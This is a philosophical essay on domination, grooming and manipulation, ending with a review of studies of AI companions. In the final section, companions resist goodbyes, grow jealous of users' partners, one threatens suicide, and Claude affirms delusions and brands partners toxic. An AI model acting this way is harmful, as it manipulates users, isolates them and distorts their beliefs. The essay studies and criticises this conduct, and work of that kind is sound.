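Philosophers in the civic republican tradition call this kind of subjection domination. In Philip Pettit's version, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and nothing forces him to take her interests into account. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never use the whip, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood. Frank Lovett makes dependency part of the definition, so that the harder it is for someone to leave a relationship, the more the other party's unchecked power over her amounts to domination.

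Clare is dominated, and so equally unfree, whether Mark planned to control her life or drifted into it, because her money, home and company depend on his goodwill.

In *On Epistemic Domination*, a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Keith Harris applies the idea to evidence. One party epistemically dominates another if it can control the evidence available to the other, and the other can't do the same in return. The dominant party need not use this power, and may use it well, as parents do when they keep unreliable information from young children. Harris also notes that heavy-handed control tends to arouse suspicion, so some governments prefer to make unwelcome information inconvenient to find. Clare might wonder why if Mark forbade her to see her sister, but if he sighs whenever the phone rings and always has plans for the weekends when her sister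 is free, she may hardly notice that the sisters have stopped meeting.

Domination can be a matter of degree, which helps answer the objection that it is too common to be a serious wrong. A woman who stops work to raise children may depend on a thoroughly decent husband for money and a home. He can reduce his domination by putting half his pay into an account in her name, and her legal rights on divorce reduce it further. Nor has he wronged her simply because she came to need him. If she falls ill and he is the only person there to look after her, he has done nothing wrong, but he would start to wrong her if he turned away a neighbour who offered to help. Mark went further, since he ended up in control of things that Clare had managed perfectly well before she met him.

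Love also makes people dependent, and nobody should want to prevent that. A woman who loves her husband will be miserable if he leaves, and no one else can replace him. But he would usually be just as miserable without her, and her love doesn't give him control of her wages or passport. The research on traumatic bonding suggests that strong attachment is not a reliable sign of love. His reaction when she finds another source of something he used to provide may be more revealing. A loving husband is pleased when his wife makes a friend or gets a pay rise, while someone in Mark's position sees it as a loss.

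Ordinary need is also different. A diabetic will die without insulin, but she doesn't have to flatter her pharmacist, because she can go to another pharmacy and he would get into trouble if he demanded favours in return for her prescription.

### Monasteries, barracks, clinics, migrants and carers

Isolation and dependency are not always wrong, since some respectable institutions take both further than Mark did. A nun in an enclosed convent, for example, owns nothing and may seldom see her family. The table compares Clare's situation with five others that are usually acceptable, although each has bad versions.

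| | Did she know the terms? | Can she talk to outsiders? | Can she really leave? | Whom must the stronger party answer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convent | Yes, after a long trial | A little, under known rules | Yes, but it gets harder with age | Church superiors and the courts |
| Military training | In outline | Little at first, more later | Often not, after an early period | Military and civilian authorities |
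| Residential rehabilitation | Yes, if the clinic is honest | Sometimes not for the first weeks | Yes, if she came voluntarily | Health inspectors, where they exist |
| Migration to join a husband | Partly | If she has a phone and a shared language | It depends on her visa and money | The police and courts, if she can reach them |
| Full-time care at home | Seldom, as illness chose for her | Only if the carer allows it | Often not | Relatives, doctors and social services |
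| Clare's life with Mark | No | Hardly | Not without money or a home | Nobody |

A convent does best on the first question. In the Catholic Church, a newcomer spends at least a year as a novice and then at least three under temporary vows before she can make permanent ones, so she has lived the life before she commits to it permanently. A convent does less well on leaving. Under church law, a nun who leaves after forty years has no claim to payment for her work, although her order is supposed to treat her fairly. If it gave her nothing, she would be free to leave in much the same sense as Clare.

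An army deliberately makes it hard to leave, and may imprison a soldier who tries. This is easier to defend if she knew about it when she enlisted, can complain to someone outside her unit, and knows her officers can also go to prison for mistreating her. The podcast's host lists high-school students recruited by the army among the possible targets of grooming. That concern is about what recruits know when they enlist. If a recruiter befriends a lonely seventeen-year-old and misleads him about what he will be doing, a fair complaints system later doesn't put that right.

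Residential treatment for addiction may cut patients off from the people they know, usually for a reason they can understand. Suppose a woman agrees to hand in her phone for two weeks and demands it back on the fifth day. The staff can remind her why she agreed and urge her to wait, but if she insists, they should return it or let her leave, because she can withdraw her consent. The clinic has a good reason to keep her from calling her dealer, but if it stops her from calling her sister because it worries the sister will ask about the fees, it is isolating her for its own benefit.

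Migration can isolate someone without anyone intending it. A woman who joins her husband abroad may know nobody else and have to rely on him to translate. How he responds matters more than how her isolation began, because he can reduce her dependence by helping her enrol in a language class or deepen it by locking up her passport. The law sometimes makes her position worse by tying her right to stay to the marriage, which gives him a power he may never have wanted. Some countries remove that power by letting an abused spouse apply to stay in her own right.

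Full-time care is the hardest case because nobody can give a man who can't get out of bed a way to leave, so his safety depends on other people seeing him. Leydon-Hardy mentions home carers who isolate elderly people by telling relatives that the person can't come to the phone or isn't well enough for visitors. The excuse is believable because it is sometimes true. The carer may be trapped as well. A daughter who looks after her father full-time can lose her job and her friends, and can't leave without abandoning him. Visits from a nurse twice a week protect both of them.

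A relationship can be acceptable even when one party can't easily leave, as with soldiers and bedridden patients. But the harder it is to leave, the more the weaker party needs someone outside the relationship who can find out how they are and help if something is wrong. That person can also notice if the terms of the relationship have changed, or lend them money to leave.

Outside checks have to work in practice. For seventeen years the American gymnastics team held training camps, about once a month, at a remote ranch in Texas. The sport's national body had designated the ranch a training centre, and the US Olympic Committee later did the same, so the people who worked there formally answered to two powerful organisations. McPhee and Dowden found that nobody took meaningful steps to make the girls safe, and Nassar abused them there, far from their parents.

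Complaining elsewhere was also difficult. A former volleyball player at his university told a trainer that his treatment had made her uncomfortable. She came away believing that she could complain only if she accused him of a crime, so she made no complaint. A complaints system that requires certainty is of little use to someone whose abuser has damaged her confidence in her own judgement.

Clare and a contented nun might both say that they have given up money and old friendships for something better, and that they don't want to leave. But Mark is the only person who asks Clare whether she wants to stay, whereas a visitor from outside the convent might have asked the nun in private, and been ready to drive her to the station if she said no.

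## Whether later approval or a good purpose can justify the process

If a visitor asked Clare in private, she might say that she is happy, that she used to be shallow and anxious, and that she is grateful to Mark. In his defence, Mark could point to her gratitude and say that he only wanted what was best for her. Even if both are true, she would have refused this life if he had offered it at the first dinner.

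Clare may be grateful for the life she has now and still object to how Mark led her to it. A man hit by a careless driver might fall in love with his physiotherapist and be glad for the rest of his life that the accident happened, but the driver was still careless and still owes him for the broken leg. That leaves the case in which Clare doesn't object to what Mark did either.

### Frankfurt on present endorsement

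The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish the craving didn't control him. According to Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, Frankfurt thinks a person is responsible for acting on a desire if she is behind it wholeheartedly and without reservation, and if it fits well with the rest of her psychology. The smoker doesn't meet these conditions, but Clare does if she wants to hand over her wages and is glad to have that desire. Cyr calls the account "structuralist" because it depends on how a person's mind is arranged when she acts, not on how it came to be that way.

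Part of the appeal of this view is that nobody chooses the values they start with. It would also be insulting to tell a contented woman of twenty-eight that her convictions aren't hers because of where she got them. Some of Frankfurt's defenders imagine a woman who springs into existence as an exact copy of an ordinary adult. If she can act freely an hour later, a person doesn't need the right sort of past to be free. But someone who thinks history matters can reply that this woman has no past, whereas Clare has one that may count against her freedom.

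Frankfurt's view is about whether Clare now acts freely and is responsible for what she does. Even if he is right and she is fully responsible for deliberately ignoring her sister in the street, Mark could still be to blame for turning her into someone who would do it.

### Christman and Mele on where a value came from

On historical views, whether people are autonomous or responsible depends partly on how they came to be as they are, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Talbert's *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* describes such views as allowing that two people could be psychological twins and behave identically, though only one is responsible. Clare might have a twin who reached the same convictions after years of living alone and reading about simplicity. On these views, the twin's convictions could be her own even if Clare's are not.

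Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that John Christman had proposed in 1991. In simpler words, a person is autonomous in having a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had;
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance; and
3. her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

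Clare didn't resist as she came to want Mark to look after her money. Whether she would have resisted if she had paid attention depends on when we imagine her doing so. At the first dinner she would have been appalled, but by the second year she might have approved of the whole process, because her standards had changed along with her life. Christman's second condition helps here, since isolation and fear of a quarrel might have stopped her reflecting. In later work he asks instead whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected, without distortion, on how she had acquired it. By that test Clare's present judgement decides the matter, but only once she knows how she came to want this.

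In Mele's best-known example, Sally was a petty and rather cruel teenager who worked hard to become kind, and by adulthood she could not have seriously considered hurting anyone. One night while she sleeps, psychologists replace her values. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon. The psychologists restore her old values the following night. Mele stipulates that Sally meets Frankfurt's conditions when she kills George, yet he thinks she isn't responsible. Cyr reports that most participants in experiments on similar cases agree.

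The example is a serious problem for Frankfurt, but Clare differs from Sally. Sally's new values bypassed her judgement completely, while Clare acquired hers over two years through decisions she made for reasons. Clare probably bears some responsibility for who she has become. To apply a historical view to her, we would have to work out how far those decisions reflected her own judgement and how far Mark had distorted it, and nobody could do that precisely.

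### Elster's fox

Mark may also have changed what Clare wants without trying to, by reducing what she could have. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox's preference changes because of what is available, and he doesn't notice that this is the reason. If Clare has lost touch with her sister and now remembers her as tiresome company, her preference may have changed in the same way.

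People also adjust to limits in ways that nobody would criticise. A runner who loses a leg may deliberately take up rowing and come to love it. Elster calls this character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks Elster never properly explains how this differs from the fox's sour grapes, and proposes that the difference depends on covert influence. He calls an influence on someone's values covert if it could explain them only while the person was unaware of it. Once the fox realises that he thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, he can't go on thinking so for that reason. The rower, however, can openly say that he took up rowing because he could no longer run.

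This suggests asking Clare whether she could say, "I value this life because Mark left me no other", and go on valuing it. If the thought would weaken her approval, that approval is probably like the fox's. If she can admit it and then give other reasons for liking her life, her approval is more like the rower's.

How a person feels about her own desires can mislead us about whether they are truly hers. Colburn borrows an example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If her desires about her desires settled what is truly hers, she would be more autonomous when she washed the dishes than when she refused. Most people would say the opposite, because they suspect that her upbringing produced the wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that she might have formed this wish by adapting to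 a society that offered independent women very little.

### The circularity objection

Friedman's example illustrates a general problem with later approval. The process that changed Clare's life also changed the standards she uses to judge that process, so her approval is a result of the process and can't show that it was justified.

The objection can be stated exactly if we treat her approval as evidence that the life is good for her:

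odds after hearing that she approves = odds before × (chance she would approve of a good life ÷ chance she would approve of a bad one)

Suppose we start by thinking that Clare's life is equally likely to be good or bad for her. If Mark's methods would make her approve of a good life 95% of the time and of a bad one 90% of the time, her approval raises the chance that her life is good only from 50% to about 51%. If she would instead approve of a good life 80% of the time and of a bad one 20% of the time, her approval raises the chance to 80%. The numbers are invented, but they show why her approval is very weak evidence if Mark's methods would probably have made her approve of a bad life too. She may still be right that her life is good.

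A defender of Mark can reply that all upbringing shapes the person who later judges it. Parents who read to their daughter every night make it likely that she will grow up to value books and thank them. The old standards by which Clare would have refused Mark's life came from her family and school, and she hadn't chosen those either. If approval never counted when the process had shaped the person giving it, no adult could sensibly be grateful for her education.

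The reply is correct about the general principle, but the formula shows why that principle doesn't justify what Mark did. A decent upbringing leaves children able to reject it, and many do reject their parents' religion or politics. Children's gratitude for their upbringing is informative because they could easily have turned out ungrateful. Mark removed the people and the money that would have made it easy for Clare to disagree with him.

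### What people say after leaving

Leaving a group changes people's values too. David Molko, for example, left the Unification Church only after deprogrammers had worked on him. If a change of mind can't justify the methods someone else used to produce it, that applies to the deprogrammers' methods as well as the church's.

Former members' accounts vary with how they left. Solomon's *A survey of ex-members of the Unification Church* (1978, analysis published in 1981) found that people who had been in contact with deprogrammers and anti-cult campaigners were more inclined to explain their membership as brainwashing. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, studied 66 people who had left. Twenty-three of them reported serious emotional problems afterwards, but after an average of nearly four years the group seemed to have settled into stable lives.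 Most kept a good deal of loyalty to the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed were more negative, and had themselves coerced other members to leave. The sociologist Stuart Wright studied people who had left new religious movements of their own accord, and 91% of them regarded their membership as entirely voluntary.

These differences don't prove that deprogramming changed what people remembered. Parents may have been more willing to hire deprogrammers for a son or daughter who was in deep trouble, and people who left on their own may have had an easier time in the group. But a survey's results could still depend heavily on whom it reaches. In one American survey of 426 former members of various groups, 70% had gone through deprogramming, compared with 13% in another survey of 301 people.

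Current members have their own reasons to remember their past as unhappy. Galanter and his colleagues had earlier given a questionnaire to 237 church members for *The "Moonies"*. The members scored below others of their age and sex on psychological well-being, but said they had been considerably more distressed before they converted. That may well be true, since unhappy people are easier to recruit. But converts would also be inclined to say so, because a wretched past makes conversion look like a rescue.

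So neither converts nor former members are neutral judges of their own experience. They are more reliable about what happened than about how to interpret it. A woman who was at Boonville can report that a member told her on the second day that the group was not religious, and others who were there can confirm or deny it. If she says the group brainwashed her, that is an interpretation, and she may have learned it from whoever helped her leave.

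### Which approvals carry weight

Clare's approval would be better evidence if she could easily have withheld it. To do that, she would need to know how Mark had changed her life and why, to have talked to people who don't depend on him, and to be able to leave without losing her home or income. Her approval would be better evidence, for example, if she went back to Mark after spending three months in her own flat, with her wages in her own account, seeing her sister every week, and after reading the messages in which he explained his plan to a friend.

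Learning about the plan might change why Clare values the life, even if she still values it. Colburn discusses a cinema that flashes subliminal pictures of ice cream during a film. A customer who finds out may lose interest, or he may find he has his own reasons for wanting an ice cream. In the second case, the pictures no longer fully explain his desire. Clare could similarly come to hold her values for reasons that Mark didn't supply.

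Clare's ability to change her mind also matters. Mele imagines a woman called Mabel who can instantly undo any change a manipulator makes to her mind. It hardly matters how Mabel got her values, because she has let them stay. Nobody has Mabel's power, but someone with savings, friends and time to think comes closer to it than Clare did in Mark's flat.

Three months may be too short. Women who have left abusive men often remain attached to them for longer than that, so Clare might go back out of attachment and mistake it for conviction. It would also be absurd to ask every happy couple to try this experiment. The conditions matter most when there is already reason for suspicion, and they apply equally to disapproval. If Clare condemned Mark after her sister had locked her in and lectured her for two weeks, we should be cautious about that judgment too.

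If she does go back fully informed, she has agreed to the life from then on, and other people should mostly leave the couple alone. But her approval comes too late to have given Mark permission. She can forgive him, but forgiving him only makes sense if he did something wrong.

### A friend who means well

Mark's other defence is that he acted for Clare's good. This defence is hard to assess because he benefited so much, so it helps to imagine someone who didn't benefit.

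Sam drinks most evenings with the same four friends, owes money and hates his job. His friend Nora thinks he would be happy as a carpenter with a quiet life, but she knows he would laugh if she said so, and she keeps the idea to herself. When his lease ends, she offers him her spare room for almost nothing. She finds him a job at a workshop that opens at six in the morning. She tells his drinking friends he wants some time alone, and lets him think they have lost interest. Before long he relies on her for his home, his work and most of his company. Two years later he is sober, good at his job and happier than he has been since school. Nora's only gain is the pleasure of seeing him well.

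If grooming and similar conduct are wrong mainly because they exploit people, Nora is innocent, because she took no unfair advantage of Sam. This would explain why most people would judge her much less harshly than Mark. But it implies that Sam has nothing to complain about when he learns what she told his friends, which is hard to accept.

Massimo Renzo thinks the method can wrong someone even when it aims at that person's happiness. If Nora exploits Sam's reasoning to get him something he wants, she still imposes an end on him, because she has not left him free to decide whether and how to pursue it. And Sam had never said he wanted to be sober or a carpenter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away at least serves a decision she made herself. Many people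 would excuse him but still think he should have found another way if he could.

*On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a 2012 conference paper, goes further. It discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. For example, she convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. The paper defends a "veto power" view, on which love, pleasure and other goods benefit a person only if he is willing to have them. If friends engineer a love affair for someone who doesn't want one, and he falls in love, they have changed what is in his interests but haven't given his earlier self anything that was in his interests then. On this view, Nora didn't benefit the Sam she started with.

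That seems too strong. Two years without heavy drinking surely did Sam some good, whatever he wanted at first. The paper allows an exception when someone's interests have shrunk, as they can in depression, and a defender of Nora might say this had happened to Sam. But Nora would be deciding that herself, and she is not impartial about her own plan.

Another objection, from *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), is that manipulators replace the choices of the person whose life is at stake with those of outsiders, who are likely to lack critical information. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of what is good for people. Nora may not know that one of the four friends looked after Sam when his mother died. Sam can't tell her that she is about to separate him from the wrong person, because he doesn't know that she is separating him from anyone. The members who kept Molko at Boonville presumably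 thought they were saving him, but their good purpose gave them no way to discover that they were mistaken.

### Gibert's argument

Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning. Gibert (2023) rejects this in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024), a critical reply, describes her examples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe, hoping to provoke a reckless shot. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Each makes someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong. If she is right, worse reasoning can't be what makes manipulation wrong. That supports her own view that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it infringes some other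 right.

Parmer replies that manipulation may still be wrong by default, in the sense of needing a special justification. Locking people up is wrong by default, yet the police don't owe a hostage taker an apology for locking him up, so the fact that nobody owes him an apology for manipulating him proves little. Basketball players have conventions that permit taunts, and Parmer thinks the ethics of hard selling and hard bargaining are in dispute. He also criticizes Gibert's account of a case in which Molly, who wants to date Tom, tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom is short, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert offers no general theory of which rights people have.

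The complaint about Molly is fair, because if Gibert can add a right whenever a case looks wrong, no case can count against her view. But she doesn't need a doubtful right to explain why Mark's conduct was wrong. If he refused to return Clare's wages when she asked, or used her phone's location to keep her from her sister, he infringed rights that nearly everyone accepts, and it makes little difference whether we also call him a manipulator. Gibert's view is less helpful about the early months, when he had taken nothing that Clare hadn't offered and may only have misled her about his plans.

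### Changing one feature at a time

In Nora's case, we can vary each feature of Mark's conduct separately. Neither Renzo nor Gibert discusses her case, so the table gives the verdicts their views seem to imply.

| Change to the story | If exploitation is the core wrong | Renzo | Gibert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Not wrong | Wrong, though perhaps excusable | Wrong, because she misled Sam about his friends |
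| Nora wants cheap labour for her own workshop | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| She explains the whole plan and Sam agrees | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| She leaves his friendships alone | Not wrong | Disputed | Probably not wrong |
| He keeps his own flat and savings | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

If Nora's aim were selfish, every view would condemn her, because she would be using Sam. But this doesn't show that her good aim in the original story makes everything else she did acceptable, which is what the views disagree about.

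Telling Sam the plan would do the most to justify what Nora does. If he hears it, agrees to avoid the four friends for six months and moves in with her, she is helping him do something difficult. She would start to wrong him if he changed his mind in March and she hid his phone. Some cases fall in between. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* accepts surprise parties because friends can sometimes assume that a surprise will be welcome. If Sam had often said that he wished someone would drag him out of the pub, Nora could assume that he would welcome some help of that kind, but she could hardly assume that he would welcome losing his friends through a lie.

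Suppose instead that she conceals her hopes but leaves his friendships alone. She offers him a cheap room and mentions a job, thinking that both will be good for him. If she does nothing more, she seems merely kind. Renzo might well agree, since Sam has good reasons to take the room and she hasn't made him respond badly to those reasons. The case is disputed if she steers him by playing on his guilt about money, even though his friends can still tell him what they think of her.

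Nora still wrongs Sam if she lets him keep his flat and savings, because she has lied to him about his friends, and he can't use his savings to correct a mistake he doesn't know he is making. The wrong would be less serious and easier to undo, since he could leave more easily if he found out. Without the flat and savings, he depends on Nora remaining as kind as she was when she began. When he can afford a place of his own, she ought to help him move. If she finds a reason for him to stay, her aim may no longer be as unselfish as it was.

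## What AI companions have been found to do

Nobody kept a record of what Mark told Clare over two years, but most of what an AI companion tells its user is in writing. Researchers can study a companion's conduct more directly than a partner's or a recruiter's if users or companies let them read the conversations. If a companion "begs" someone to stay, it has produced a message that would be begging if a person had sent it, but researchers can't tell from the message whether the system feels anything.

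### Intimacy and requests for care

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Ten were still in the relationship. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so Chen and Hiniker could check some of what the companions had written. Some participants used companion apps such as Replika, while others had grown attached to general assistants such as ChatGPT.

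Several companions moved the relationship forward before the user suggested doing so. One woman's companion ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. A man who used ChatGPT recalled that his companion started flirting before there was any romance between them. In a scene they were writing together, he put them in separate rooms, and the companion moved itself into his.

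These steps were small and invited an answer, like the disclosures in Elliott's model of grooming. But interviews with users can't show whether anything in these systems chose the steps to reach a goal.

The companions also asked for care. One woman said good morning to hers and told it she loved it, and it repeatedly asked whether she really did. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied with a worry that he might stop talking to it once his life got better, and he asked what had made it concerned. Other participants described feeling obliged to comfort their companions. The message to the student is the more troubling one because it presents an improvement in his life as a loss to the companion, just as Mark would have seen a pay rise for Clare as a loss to himself.

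Two women complained that saying no did little to stop their companions from turning the conversation to sex. One companion apologised and soon started again, and the other replied that sexuality was part of its nature. Another participant had picked his app because it allowed explicit pictures, so not everyone objected to sexual content.

One woman's AI boyfriend would act angry and block her, and she had to win it back. Her app allowed a limited number of free messages a day, which she used up quickly during arguments, and then she had to pay for more.

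Chen and Hiniker conclude that the makers of these systems design them to hold on to their users. They have better evidence that the systems hold on to users than that the makers designed them to. A language model can produce messages that nobody at the company planned, and on some platforms other users write the characters. The argument that led to a paywall may have been a sales technique or a profitable accident, and the woman who paid could not have known which.

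The interviews also can't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online forums and approached people who had already posted about their AI relationships. People whose companions had done nothing remarkable would have had little reason to volunteer. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share, mostly in answer to prompts about key moments.

### Friends, partners and parents

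Mark cut Clare off from her sister, so companions' reactions to the other people in a user's life are especially relevant. These reactions are mixed, sometimes within a single message.

The clearest hostility was towards the boyfriend of one of Chen and Hiniker's participants. When she mentioned him, her companion asked why she had another man. It responded slightly more warmly when she began calling him her "boy best friend". While she was visiting his city, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else and claiming that it could be better. Another woman told her companion that she was going to a party in a dress, and it told her to change because the dress would attract attention. Stark's examples of coercive control include rules about clothes.

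Another user had created that second companion, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. The woman didn't know the book, and the companion had seemed like a gentleman at first. The jealousy may have come as much from that user as from the company that ran the companion, but she hadn't asked for it either way.

A third participant's parents did not support her going to a concert. Her companion replied that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand. Chen and Hiniker cite this as a case of a companion presenting itself as the only one who truly understands the user. The reply seems milder than that, because a good friend might say much the same to a disappointed young woman, and the companion did not tell her to hide anything from her parents or stop talking to them. It would be more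 worrying if the companion said this after every family disagreement, but we can't tell from one excerpt whether it did.

A companion can also weaken a user's other relationships by taking the user's side. One woman said if she described a problem with her boyfriend, her companion would tell her she was right and he was wrong. It had heard only her account. She liked the support and turned to it more often.

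Some companions encouraged contact with other people. When a woman told her Replika that she would like to go out and talk to people instead, it agreed that she should, and added that until then she always had Replika. Her friends would want it to agree, but the added reassurance makes staying in a little easier.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, found similar encouragement in conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated for research. A companion called Lexa urged a woman with serious family troubles to look for human support and suggested a therapist, but she answered that she couldn't afford one. A chatbot set up as a dating coach advised a user who had cheated on a partner to show care and give the partner space. These replies suggest that not every companion tries to steer users away from other people.

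### Replies to a goodbye

Saying goodbye is a clear and harmless decision, so it is fairly easy to see whether a companion respects it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested this on six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. The language model GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them classified the replies.

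De Freitas and colleagues judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, compared with 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, built for mental wellness, produced no manipulative replies. The average for the first five is 37.4%, and including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. Later in the paper, they refer to "nearly half", which their counts don't support. They also call the farewell messages "real farewells" in the abstract, although no human user wrote them.

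The most common kind of reply on the list suggested that the user was leaving too soon. This kind is easy to defend, since a host might say "You're leaving already?" at the door without manipulating anyone. Even if we discard all of those, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps still fall into the other kinds on the list. In around fifty of these, the companion described holding the user back or refused permission to leave. The user had said nothing to invite this, though a few of these replies may have suited the character, since the researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps.

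De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a ready-made goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the results and how often each tactic appeared in the apps. Some of the apps' replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

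| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | Not applicable | 0.2 | 16 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 |
| Suggests that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.9 | 42 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 |
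| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.6 | 63 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

De Freitas and colleagues report increases of up to fourteen times. The multiple is large because people who received the neutral farewell sent almost nothing. The most effective reply, in which Jessie mentioned wanting to say "one more thing", added about three messages and eighty seconds. Part of that increase is ordinary conversation, since a remark like this, unlike "take care", calls for an answer.

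People stayed out of curiosity about the hint of something more, not because they were enjoying themselves, and the pushier replies made some of them angry enough to write back. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in more than four in ten the person answered politely. One participant reassured Jessie after it wrote that it feared being left alone. Some people apparently find it hard to walk out on a program, much as Milgram's participants found it hard to refuse an experimenter to his face.

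The effect did not depend on closeness. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of something more worked equally well after people had chatted for five minutes and for fifteen. In another, people read one of the replies and said how they would feel about the app. The needy and restraining replies made them much keener to stop using it. The hint, which had kept people longest, did not, although they rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

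These participants were paid strangers who were required to chat with Jessie, so the results don't show what happens between a person and a companion they have used for two years. Most conversations also end without a farewell. De Freitas and colleagues looked at three other sets of chatbot conversations and found farewells in only 12% to 23% of them, though they were more common in longer conversations.

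Companions can send stronger messages when a user tries to leave for good. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should. When the woman with the jealous character from a book tried to end the relationship, the character threatened suicide. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now scared to try another AI relationship. Threatening suicide is a recognised way of trapping a partner. This is the worst case in the interviews, but it is only one case, and another user had made the character.

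### Conversations that the user leads

In many conversations the user does most of the leading. The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a general assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act in ways that did not fit her values. Usually they could measure only this potential, because a conversation seldom shows what someone truly values or what she did next.

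Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might severely distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

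In the cases that distorted reality, a user typically suspected that someone was watching her, or believed she had a divine mission, and asked Claude whether she was right. Claude seldom made things up, but it emphatically confirmed what she believed, and in most of these conversations the user's claims grew as they went on. Unlike Clare, who accepted the steps Mark proposed, these users proposed the steps themselves and Claude accepted them. Claude still contributed to the result, since a friend who said at the outset that the car across the road was probably just parked there might have kept the claims from growing.

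Users also asked Claude to judge the people in their lives. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, after hearing only the user's side. Sharma and colleagues count this as a risk because Claude supplied the verdict instead of helping users reach their own. Some of these verdicts may have been correct. If Clare had described her finances to Claude and it had told her that Mark was controlling her, it would have been doing what her sister tried to do. The researchers could not tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, because they too had only the user's account.

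Some users addressed Claude as "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions, or checked with it before almost everything they did. A few of the most dependent users avoided other sources of help that Claude had recommended. In other conversations, the user made Claude play the servant.

Users seem to like conversations that could disempower them. Sharma and colleagues also examined chats from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had left feedback. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than the average chat. This matters because developers have used such ratings in training. Rating is optional, so users who leave ratings may not be typical. But the result fits what happened to users who acted on what Claude had told them. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, and one thanked Claude for saving the day.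 Those who had sent a message Claude wrote for them often regretted it, sometimes at once.

Sharma and colleagues had far more data than anyone else, but for privacy reasons they examined each conversation separately, so they could see a belief grow within one conversation but not a relationship change over a year. Claude models screened and rated the conversations. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this test is lenient because a model could rate a harmless conversation as mildly risky and still pass.

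Nguyen and colleagues also mainly measured what users did. They read 114 conversations from 110 adults, after removing those that were purely storytelling, and found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63% of them. That figure is easy to misread because the fourteen signs include talking about one's private life and treating the companion as a genuine social partner, which most people who want a companion will do. They found harm that they could connect to the companion in only twelve conversations, about 10%. Five conversations accounted for three-fifths of the messages that showed a sign of overreliance.

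In the harmful conversations, the companion was sometimes inattentive rather than too warm. When one man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked him his name, and he was furious that it hadn't listened.

Nguyen and colleagues hope that software could spot the signs early. For twelve of the fourteen signs, at least one language model did well on test sets in which a fifth of the messages showed the sign. The signs are much rarer in real conversations. For example, users let the companion settle an emotional question for them in 87 of 12,726 messages. If a detector caught 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, about 92% of its warnings would be right on the test set. On the real conversations, it would give about 78 correct warnings and 253 false ones, so fewer than a quarter would be right. A company that interrupted users whenever the detector gave a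 warning would mostly interrupt people who hadn't shown the sign.

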